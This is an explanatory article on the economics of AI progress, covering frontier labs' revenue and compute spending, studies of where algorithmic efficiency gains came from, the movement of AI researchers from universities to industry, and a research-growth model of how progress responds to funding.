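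METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, though it is very unsure of this. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR had found in earlier experiments that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. Even if these reports are accurate, a twelvefold gain in staff productivity coincided with only a doubling of the pace of progress. That could happen if researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs and experiments to finish.

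If METR is right, AI assistance fits within the commercial explanation. Anthropic's agents run on the same expensive chips as its customers' requests, and a university group could not afford to run agents at nearly that scale. Money would then have sped up research by paying for inference inside the company, which counts of training compute exclude.

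## How revenue becomes compute, and compute becomes better methods

Customers and investors pay frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability available. The labs rent chips from hyperscalers, which build the data centres, and divide the chips between their customers and their own researchers. Anthropic published figures for most of these steps in its October 2026 share sale prospectus.

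### From customers to chips

Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Almost half came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of June, and the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amazon and Google, which are among the largest investors at about $18 billion and $23 billion, also rent computing power to Anthropic. Critics call such deals circular because part of the investment returns to the investor as rent. The deals can make demand for cloud computing look stronger than it is, but this matters less for research, since researchers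 get the chips either way.

The scale argument assumes that revenue pays for further research. This has only recently become true of Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its compute bill of $8.95 billion. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had less than $4.6 billion in revenue (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute that year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026), more than its reported revenue of $13.07 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The gap was much wider at Z.ai, which spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and had $27 million in revenue, according to Epoch AI. For most of the boom, investors paid for the research in the hope of later revenue.

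Labs also have to order compute long before they need it, so a sudden rise in revenue does not speed up research straight away. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so the compute it has today depends on what it expected to sell a year or more ago. Its sales grew much faster than its capacity, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic can rent extra chips at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

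Ordering too much computing would be more dangerous for Anthropic than ordering too little. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in contracts for future computing, and Anthropic must pay for much of it even if it doesn't use the chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that Anthropic has not disclosed a total, and that such sums combine firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by one year could bankrupt the company.

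Lenders also pay for some of the chips. In one deal, a special-purpose company borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt.

### The data centres

The companies that build data centres spend far more than the labs do. For 2026, Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $140 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). In July, Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the money would go to AI (NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*).

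Capital expenditure by these four companies and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Continuing that trend would bring the total to $770 billion in 2026, somewhat more than companies and analysts expected at the time. The five companies' latest forecasts add up to about $820 billion, although Oracle's covers a financial year that ends in May 2027.

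In the 2010s Google could pay for AI out of its advertising profits. At some companies, profits no longer cover the current expansion. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the latest twelve months. The five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Their building programme therefore depends partly on lenders' confidence.

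Only a small part of this capacity goes to frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used much of that share to serve customers. The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and other software. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the total, so their compute has grown faster than the world's, but this can't continue indefinitely.

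OpenAI's compute budget has risen from about $7 billion in 2024 to a planned $50 billion in 2026. The share spent on research fell from nearly three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, while Anthropic's research share rose. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models accounted for at least $1.2 billion of its $2.33 billion compute bill in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion, or two thirds, a year later. A lab can therefore win many more customers and still give a larger share of its compute to research, though some of Anthropic's internal use may have little to do with developing models.

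### Why experiments cost more than the final run

The table lists each company's spending on research compute and the share that Denain and Wu estimated for final runs. The last column is the product of the two.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
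| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For OpenAI's total, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research. The charge was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

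The most expensive final run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. If it used 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $350 million, most of the estimated total cost of all OpenAI's final runs.

For most other models, the estimate starts from the number of operations in the training run:

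chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Suppose a training run takes 10^24 operations on chips that can do 989 trillion operations a second, and the chips average a quarter of that speed. The run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu made this calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai with a range of speeds and prices. They compared the results with the research spending the companies disclosed when they sold shares, allowing three months between the spending and a model's release.

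The shares are rough, but the conclusion does not depend on precise figures. Even if the final runs had cost twice as much as estimated, they would still have taken less than half of each company's research compute budget. However, the shares measure money rather than operations. Researchers leave chips idle while they fix errors or wait for the next test, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

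Experiments cost so much because a leading lab has many plausible ideas and doesn't know which will work. If a lab tests 200 ideas and spends 2% of the cost of the final training run on each, the tests cost four times as much as the final run. Smaller tests would save money, but some ideas show their full value only in large models.

### Taking a language model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, traces the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. The paper measures each invention's efficiency gain as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same result.

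The researchers began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. This is called an ablation experiment. Few of the changes were worth much:

- Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range gave a gain of 1.87.
- A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67.
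- A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44.
- Changing how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. When the researchers restored four older components one at a time, multiplying the results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but restoring all four at once caused a 1.33-fold loss. The researchers attribute this to the parts of a system suiting one another, so that swapping single parts exaggerates what each one contributed. A Ford Model T engine, for example, would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

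All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a gain of only 7.9 in small models. Adding published estimates for changes that were hard to test still left the total below 100.

The researchers attributed most of the missing gain to scale. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can connect any two words directly. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

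For example, if a transformer reaches a fairly high error with one unit of compute, an LSTM needs 7.9 units to match it. To reach a lower error, the curves fitted to the experiments imply that the transformer needs about 27 units and the LSTM about 780, or 29 times as much. The ratios of 7.9 and 29 come from the revised paper; an earlier version gave 6.3 and 26. The transformer's design was the same in both comparisons, but its measured advantage more than tripled because the models were larger.

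The other change that depended on scale was in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The 2020 rule, which came from experiments with small models, did little harm at that scale but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

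Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare them in logarithms, and on that scale the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total. For a very small run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

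Growth in compute can look like progress in algorithms. Even if nobody changed a modern transformer design, it would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as developers spent more on compute, but it would show no progress relative to an ordinary transformer.

The numbers are uncertain because the researchers extrapolated the curves from models of at most 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction puts the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have studied LSTM scaling much less than transformer scaling. The transformer and Chinchilla remain the main sources of the gain in all these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

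Groups with less money than the rich companies may also have been able to find these gains. The typical 2023 model in this calculation used 1.3 × 10^22 operations. That costs about $30,000 at $2 an hour for an H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed, so a university group could now afford several such runs. It could not afford hundreds, or even one run on the scale of GPT-4o, which used roughly 800 to 4,000 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

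### Better data as an alternative explanation

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks this is a serious omission, because models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to methods that help only with more compute.

An experiment from September 2026 supports Ho. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers used a trained program to select the most useful text.

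Careful data selection may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from poorer text too. The experiment also understates the value of work on model design that was meant to make large training runs possible. Very large runs can exhaust memory or become unstable, and a method that prevents this is very valuable even if it saves no compute in a small model. The result also does not show that the gains from data required a frontier lab's budget, since all the collections were public.

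### Where the methods began

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to find out how much compute their inventors needed. Both are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and their makers described the training in detail. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it.

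The table converts some of these totals into dollars, again assuming that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed. It leaves out salaries and any failed attempts that the inventors did not report.

| Method | Year | Origin | What it does | Reported experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Academic, UK | Splits rare words into common pieces | $20 |
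| Transformer | 2017 | Google | Connects any two words in a text directly | $90 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Academic, Germany | Adjusts parameters while keeping them small | $40 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Academic, UK | Keeps a network's internal numbers steady with less arithmetic | $300 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Academic, US | Gets a transformer's usual result with less movement of data in memory | $1,400 |
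| Context parallelism | 2023 | Academic, US | Splits one long text across many chips | $2,200 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Academic, US | Saves the best data for the end of training | $280,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | DeepSeek | Cuts the memory a model needs while it answers | $350,000 |

The transformer is the most important method in the catalogue. Its inventors worked at Google, but they trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, and many universities could have paid for the experiments.

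A small group may be unable to develop a method even when the computation would cost little. Developing context parallelism took few operations but required hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s, because the method spreads work across many chips. Experiments have also become larger. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, the total number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose about 1.3-fold. The growth in operations may partly reflect what researchers had available rather than what they needed.

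Barnett finds that about half of the 36 methods would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, and concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow it substantially, but the two studies measure different things. Barnett counts the compute used in the experiments that introduced each method. This leaves out failures and much of the later work that established the methods' value in large models, which appear in other papers or were never published. Even if a method took little compute to invent, it may take a lot to pick it out from hundreds of others that looked equally good.

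DeepSeek shows how a small training run can hide such a search. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and even if it is correct, it covers only the final model. DeepSeek's published experiments on two of the methods behind that model each used at least about 3,000 times as much compute as the original transformer experiments. DeepSeek is good evidence that better methods can make up for fewer chips, but it did not develop those methods on a university budget.

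### Invention and selection

Companies invent many of the methods they use. Barnett's table labels four of the ten methods from before 2020 as academic, but only three of the 26 since then. These counts probably exaggerate the shift toward industry, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues and each method gets only one label even if people from both sectors worked on it. The table also leaves out post-training, so it doesn't show who invented the methods behind reasoning models.

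Industry's lead is clearest in methods for spreading a training run across many chips, where companies produced eight of the nine methods in the catalogue. Hardly any university has a computer large enough to run into the problems these methods solve. Commercial scale both created these problems for researchers and gave them the means to solve them.

For other methods, the evidence better supports the view that industry's main advantage is finding out which ideas scale. The initial experiments were often cheap, including at companies, and academic groups have continued to produce methods that the largest models use. But academic groups usually cannot compare many candidate methods in large models. If so, more money would speed up progress mainly by shortening the time it takes to find out how good a good idea is.

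The difference could be especially large for methods that are worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise. A group with eight chips would reasonably abandon such a method and might never learn that it works better at large scale.

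## What happens when researchers leave universities for companies

Companies need researchers as well as chips, and most of those researchers trained at universities. When a company hires a professor, the number of people working on AI stays the same. The move speeds up research only if the professor gets more done at the company, or if the pay draws other people into the field. The university also loses a teacher and, usually, most of the professor's future papers.

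### Pay and departures

The best evidence on American researchers comes from employment records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched researchers' scientific papers to US Census Bureau data on their jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Earlier studies mostly tracked people through their publications, so they could not follow anyone who stopped publishing.

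Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including the hospitals that hired some of the older researchers who left universities. Much of the shift came from industry growing faster than universities, which also grew. The number of academic AI researchers in the data roughly tripled, from 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500.

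The pay gap was widest among the highest-paid researchers. In 2001 an AI researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 at a university. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars, so the gap had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million. Industry pay here excludes unexercised stock options. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a later reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

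Some of this money buys no additional research, because doubling the pay of somebody who would have worked on AI anyway doesn't add a researcher to the field. High pay helps mainly by attracting newcomers, and they take years to train, as Roger Schank complained in 1984. The number of AI researchers in the Census data grew about fivefold in twenty years, which suggests that higher pay attracted newcomers. But by the 2010s more than half of those in industry were born outside the United States, so other countries may have lost some of the researchers the United States gained.

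Academic AI researchers became more likely to leave for industry as pay rose. About 2.2% left each year around 2010, and 3.4% in the early 2020s. Most who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of those under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those over 40. After 2017, younger researchers moved more often to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, while moves to other companies stayed level. Akcigit and colleagues connect this increase with the transformer, which suited companies with a lot of data and computing power. However, some of the increase may reflect Google entering this group when it turned 20 in 2018.

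### What people produce after they move

To estimate what academics who left for industry would have done otherwise, Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. Colleagues who stayed put would be a poor comparison, because people who change jobs may be more ambitious than others, or less happy where they are. The comparison runs from three years before the move to three years after it, but excludes the year just before the move, when looking for a job may disrupt people's work.

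Relative to the comparison group, the leavers published 25% fewer papers in the year of the move and 65% fewer three years later. Their patents rose by 530%, but only from 0.06 a year each to about 0.4, while the loss of papers came to more than one a year each. The patent estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly double the original rate to 18 times it. The 65% fall in papers is fairly certain to lie between 57% and 71%.

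The two groups' output had followed similar trends before they moved, so the drop in papers is very likely related to the move. But the new job may not have caused all of it. Some researchers may join companies because they are tired of writing papers, and they would have published less anyway. The 65% figure may also overstate the fall, because the comparison group may have been doing unusually well. Its members averaged 3.4 papers a year before they moved, against 2.1 for the leavers, and a better university post may have raised their output further.

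The analysis also covers only people who stayed in industry for several years, so it can't show what happens when a professor spends a year at a company and comes back. All the moves took place by 2018, and companies have since become more secretive. More fundamentally, papers and patents don't measure how much a person helps improve a model, since a research engineer who fixes a problem in a large training run may produce neither.

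### How companies choose whom to hire

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists through their published papers and online professional profiles, focusing on six large employers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). Three years after finishing a PhD in 2005, 5% of graduates worked at one of these firms and 26% had tenure-track university jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

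They then tested whether a published paper helps someone get hired. Authors with more publications are more likely to join the big firms, but they may be better researchers, or keener on industry. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, makes it possible to separate these explanations because it publishes the referees' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Editors accept most papers with high scores and reject most with low ones. For papers with scores in between, acceptance depends a good deal on luck. When another leading conference, NeurIPS, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second set of reviewers rejected about 60% of those the first had accepted.

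Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in referee scores, age, education and job history, until the two groups matched on average. Among authors who did not already work at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and recent PhDs in temporary research posts, the effect reached 9.4 points.

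Since the researchers' papers were of similar quality, the firms must have been responding partly to the acceptance itself. To decide whom to hire, companies therefore rely on a system that universities largely run, in which academics train students and referee papers. Companies get this benefit from academic research without paying its full cost, and it would shrink if too many of the people who provide it left universities. The experiment does not show whether the people hired went on to do better work.

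### The papers the public did not get

To estimate the effect on published research, Miserocchi and colleagues also compared people whose first recorded move was to one of the six firms with people whose first move was to a tenure-track job. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer other computer science papers, relative to the new academics. Across everyone who chose a top firm, that adds up to about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers a year.

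The missing AI papers are a modest part of the field's output. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The estimate is also rough, because people who went to the firms had been publishing more and more in the years before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues warn that the estimate is too high if these researchers were making a special effort to get hired, since their output would have dropped anyway, and too low if they were getting better at research.

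The figure may also be too high because it counts each researcher who joins Google as one fewer tenure-track researcher, when universities usually have other applicants for the job. If a university hires one of them, the public loses only the difference between what the first choice would have published there and what the replacement publishes. That difference could be large for an exceptional researcher, though probably not for most.

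The papers lost when researchers moved to companies may also have been less important than those they still published. After moving, researchers published fewer papers overall but became more likely to publish AI papers that ranked among the most-cited tenth. Citation counts favor companies, though, because their research gets more attention online. Akcigit and colleagues cite a study by Jurowetzki and others, which found that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work. But that study also relies on published papers, and companies have the most reason to keep their newest ideas secret.

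Neither labour study has much data on China. Akcigit and colleagues cover only the United States, and only 3 to 6% of the researchers in Miserocchi and colleagues' worldwide sample are in China. Google had more authors at NeurIPS than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University had the most. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that 41% of the conference's authors that year worked in China and 34% in the United States. A shortage of American papers would slow public research less if Chinese universities kept publishing.

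### The departures of 2026 and the new PhDs

Well-known professors have continued to leave. In July 2026 Meta hired two computer scientists, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarises a report by The Information. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply this year and that he expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there.

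Companies are also hiring from other departments. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won mathematics' most prestigious award and announced minutes later that he would join OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between May and July to study AI's effect on jobs. The dean of Stanford's business school told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty, and two of her professors are away this year (The News International, 2026, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*). Economists who study the labour market probably won't make models improve faster, so counting every professor AI companies hire would exaggerate the effect on the pace of AI progress.

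A list of famous names can't show how common such moves are. The figures for new PhDs cover far more people, and since 2022 they have moved in the other direction. Stanford HAI takes them from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada:

| Year of PhD | To industry | To academia | To government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
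| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The share of new AI PhDs going to industry fell by 12 percentage points, while the number stayed roughly flat. Nearly all the growth in new PhDs after 2022 went to academia, whereas in the previous twelve years it had nearly all gone to industry. In its list of highlights, Stanford HAI mistakenly writes that industry's share "has stayed flat".

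Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, and it does count against the claim that universities can no longer attract young researchers. But the table covers people at the start of their careers, while the departures of 2026 involve established professors, whom new PhDs can't immediately replace as supervisors. The figures also don't separate professorships from temporary research posts, and they stop with the class of 2024. Companies may have preferred to spend their money on a few proven researchers instead of many beginners, which would fit both the flat number of new hires and the very large offers to top researchers.

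### Faster research now, fewer researchers later

A professor who joins a frontier lab can test ideas on large models, which few universities can afford, and has engineers to help run the experiments. Lab staff can also use AI models months before the public can. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher's agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Gonzalez said that after using such resources, it would be very hard to go back to supervising students with hardly any equipment.

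Neither labour study measures how much more a researcher gets done with these advantages. The gain should be large for someone whose ideas can only be tested at scale, and small for someone who works on theory. In the first few years after a move, the best AI systems probably improve faster while public knowledge grows more slowly, because the results go into the employer's models first.

The harm to teaching comes later. As Miserocchi and colleagues note, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students started fewer companies after technology firms hired away their AI professors. Start-ups are only an indirect measure of research, but the result suggests that the students missed something useful. Established companies that hire professors may also reduce the number of new companies in their own industry. Professors' students also contribute directly. One of Koyejo's PhD students at Stanford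 developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

An American PhD usually takes five or six years, so a student who would have started in 2027 with a professor who left in 2026 would have graduated in about 2032, and might have done their best work some years later. The departures of 2026 therefore can't do much to reduce the supply of experienced researchers before the early 2030s.

Universities kept training more AI researchers after companies' first wave of hiring began around 2013. The number of new AI PhDs with a known job in industry, academia or government rose from 123 in 2015 to 442 in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the departures, and it doesn't measure how well they were taught. The first wave was also probably less harmful than more recent departures. Before ChatGPT, many corporate labs let professors keep a part-time university post and go on teaching, according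 to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). If researchers who leave now stop teaching altogether, the record of the first wave understates the likely harm.

A future shortage would also be hard to blame on the professors who left. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert) reports preliminary figures showing that US graduate computing programmes, including master's programmes, have lost 27.1% of their students in two years. The weak market for entry-level programmers is a more obvious cause of that decline than a lack of teachers.

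A shortage of new PhDs in the 2030s might not slow AI much if AI systems are doing most of the research by then. Otherwise, companies will be short of researchers because they are now hiring the professors who would have trained them.

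## Why a growing industry and a large one have different effects

A company that hires more researchers and gives them more chips should find better methods sooner. But a large industry may not keep improving its methods faster than a small one, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. With these diminishing returns, an industry has to keep growing to keep improving at the same rate.

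### A formula for research

Economists usually describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the methods, measured by how little compute they need to reach a given capability. If A doubles, reaching that capability takes half the compute. R is research input, meaning researchers and the compute for their experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the input makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some people test the same ideas or wait for one another's results. The exponent β represents diminishing returns. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the methods halves their percentage rate of improvement for the same research input.

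For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. R^λ grows at λ times the rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the rate of A, so

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The size of R does not appear in this equation. If one field is a hundred times as large as another but both grow at the same rate, their methods eventually improve at the same rate. The larger field has better methods throughout, but its lead does not widen.

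Epoch AI has estimated these growth rates for the years after ChatGPT's release, mostly from OpenAI's figures. It gives them in natural logarithms, in which 0.69 means doubling every year and 1.1 means tripling. Spending on compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Compute counts for twice as much as staff, because it takes roughly two thirds of research spending:

growth rate of R = ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

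Methods improved at about 1.1, so λ/β is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

Suppose such a field doubled in size overnight and then kept growing as before. If β is 1, the rate of improvement would jump from 1.1 to 2.1, fall to 1.3 after a year, and be close to 1.1 again after three years. The field's methods would remain about 1.9 times as good as they would have been without the doubling. That is a lead of seven months, about the time a field growing this fast takes to double in size.

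### When growth stops

Now suppose that research input almost stops growing, and its rate falls from 1.15 to 0.1, or about 10% a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on how AI systems might speed up AI research, give the equation for what happens next. In the notation used here, it is

rate at which the pace changes = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

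At first this is strongly negative, because methods are still improving quickly while the input hardly grows. If β is 1, the rate of improvement drops from 1.1 to about 0.56 after one year and 0.30 after three, and eventually approaches 0.10. Progress slows by almost three quarters in the first three years, even though the field loses no researchers or chips and continues to grow.

The speed of the decline depends on β, but Epoch AI's growth rates give only the ratio λ/β, and several pairs of λ and β fit it. The table converts the rates into the factor by which methods would improve in a year at each point.

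| β | λ | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

All three rows end at about 1.1, but the slowdown takes many years when β is low. A β much above 1 would require λ to also be above 1, which would mean that researchers speed one another up more than they duplicate work. The first row is therefore close to the fastest decline we should expect from these figures.

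The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much commercial growth has sped up progress. In the Census data that Akcigit and colleagues used, the number of academic AI researchers in the United States grew by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2020. If each had a fixed budget for compute, and the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, research input would have grown at about 0.29. Methods would then have improved by about a third a year in the long run, instead of tripling. The calculation assumes that no government would have provided more money, and it uses the λ/β of a company that could read everybody else's papers. But the gap is so large that, if the formula is roughly right, commercial growth probably explains much of the present pace.

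### Why the estimates are weak

OpenAI's staff and chips are only part of the research input behind its models, since it also uses ideas from universities and competitors. Research input outside the leading companies probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, total input grew by less than 1.15, and the true λ/β is higher than 0.96. When Epoch AI used counts of published papers as the input instead, its central estimates of λ/β for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning were all above 1 but very uncertain.

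The rate at which methods improve is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list recent estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. With research input growing at 1.15, these would put λ/β between 0.35 and 2. They assume that methods improve threefold a year and that research input also triples, which gives a value of about 1. This is close to Epoch AI's result, but the two estimates rely on much of the same evidence.

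The formula may also be wrong for AI. Jones designed it for whole economies, where research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a field that more than triples its input annually. One doubtful assumption is that λ stays the same as the field grows. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because somebody has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. If this is right, λ falls when a field expands quickly, and some of the money is wasted when funding grows fastest.

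None of this affects the main conclusion as long as β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of farming, semiconductors and other industries which found that steady progress needs ever more research effort, and they report similar findings for software. A large AI field that stopped growing could keep up today's pace only if AI were unlike these industries.

### Researchers and chips can hold each other back

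Research input combines people and compute, and the result depends on how well one can replace the other. Epoch AI's weighting, which counts compute twice as heavily as staff, implies that they can replace each other fairly well. Doubling compute alone would raise research input by 59%, and doubling staff alone would raise it by 26%. If people and chips were strict complements, like drivers and lorries, doubling only one would add nothing.

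There are good reasons both to expect and to doubt that researchers can substitute for chips. A careful researcher can design a better experiment that needs fewer chips. But somebody eventually has to test each idea, and the tests become more expensive as models get larger.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily compute and staff can replace each other by looking at how four AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Values above 1 mean that the two replace each other easily, and values near 0 mean that they hardly do. Their first estimate was 2.58. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that researchers need, they got −0.10, which is impossible in theory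 but close enough to zero to suggest that compute and staff are strict complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

If compute and labour are complements, a shortage of either could slow the industry even when funding is plentiful. A company that could not get enough chips would gain little by hiring. This year's departures from universities might also lead to a shortage of experienced researchers, which would make extra chips less useful.

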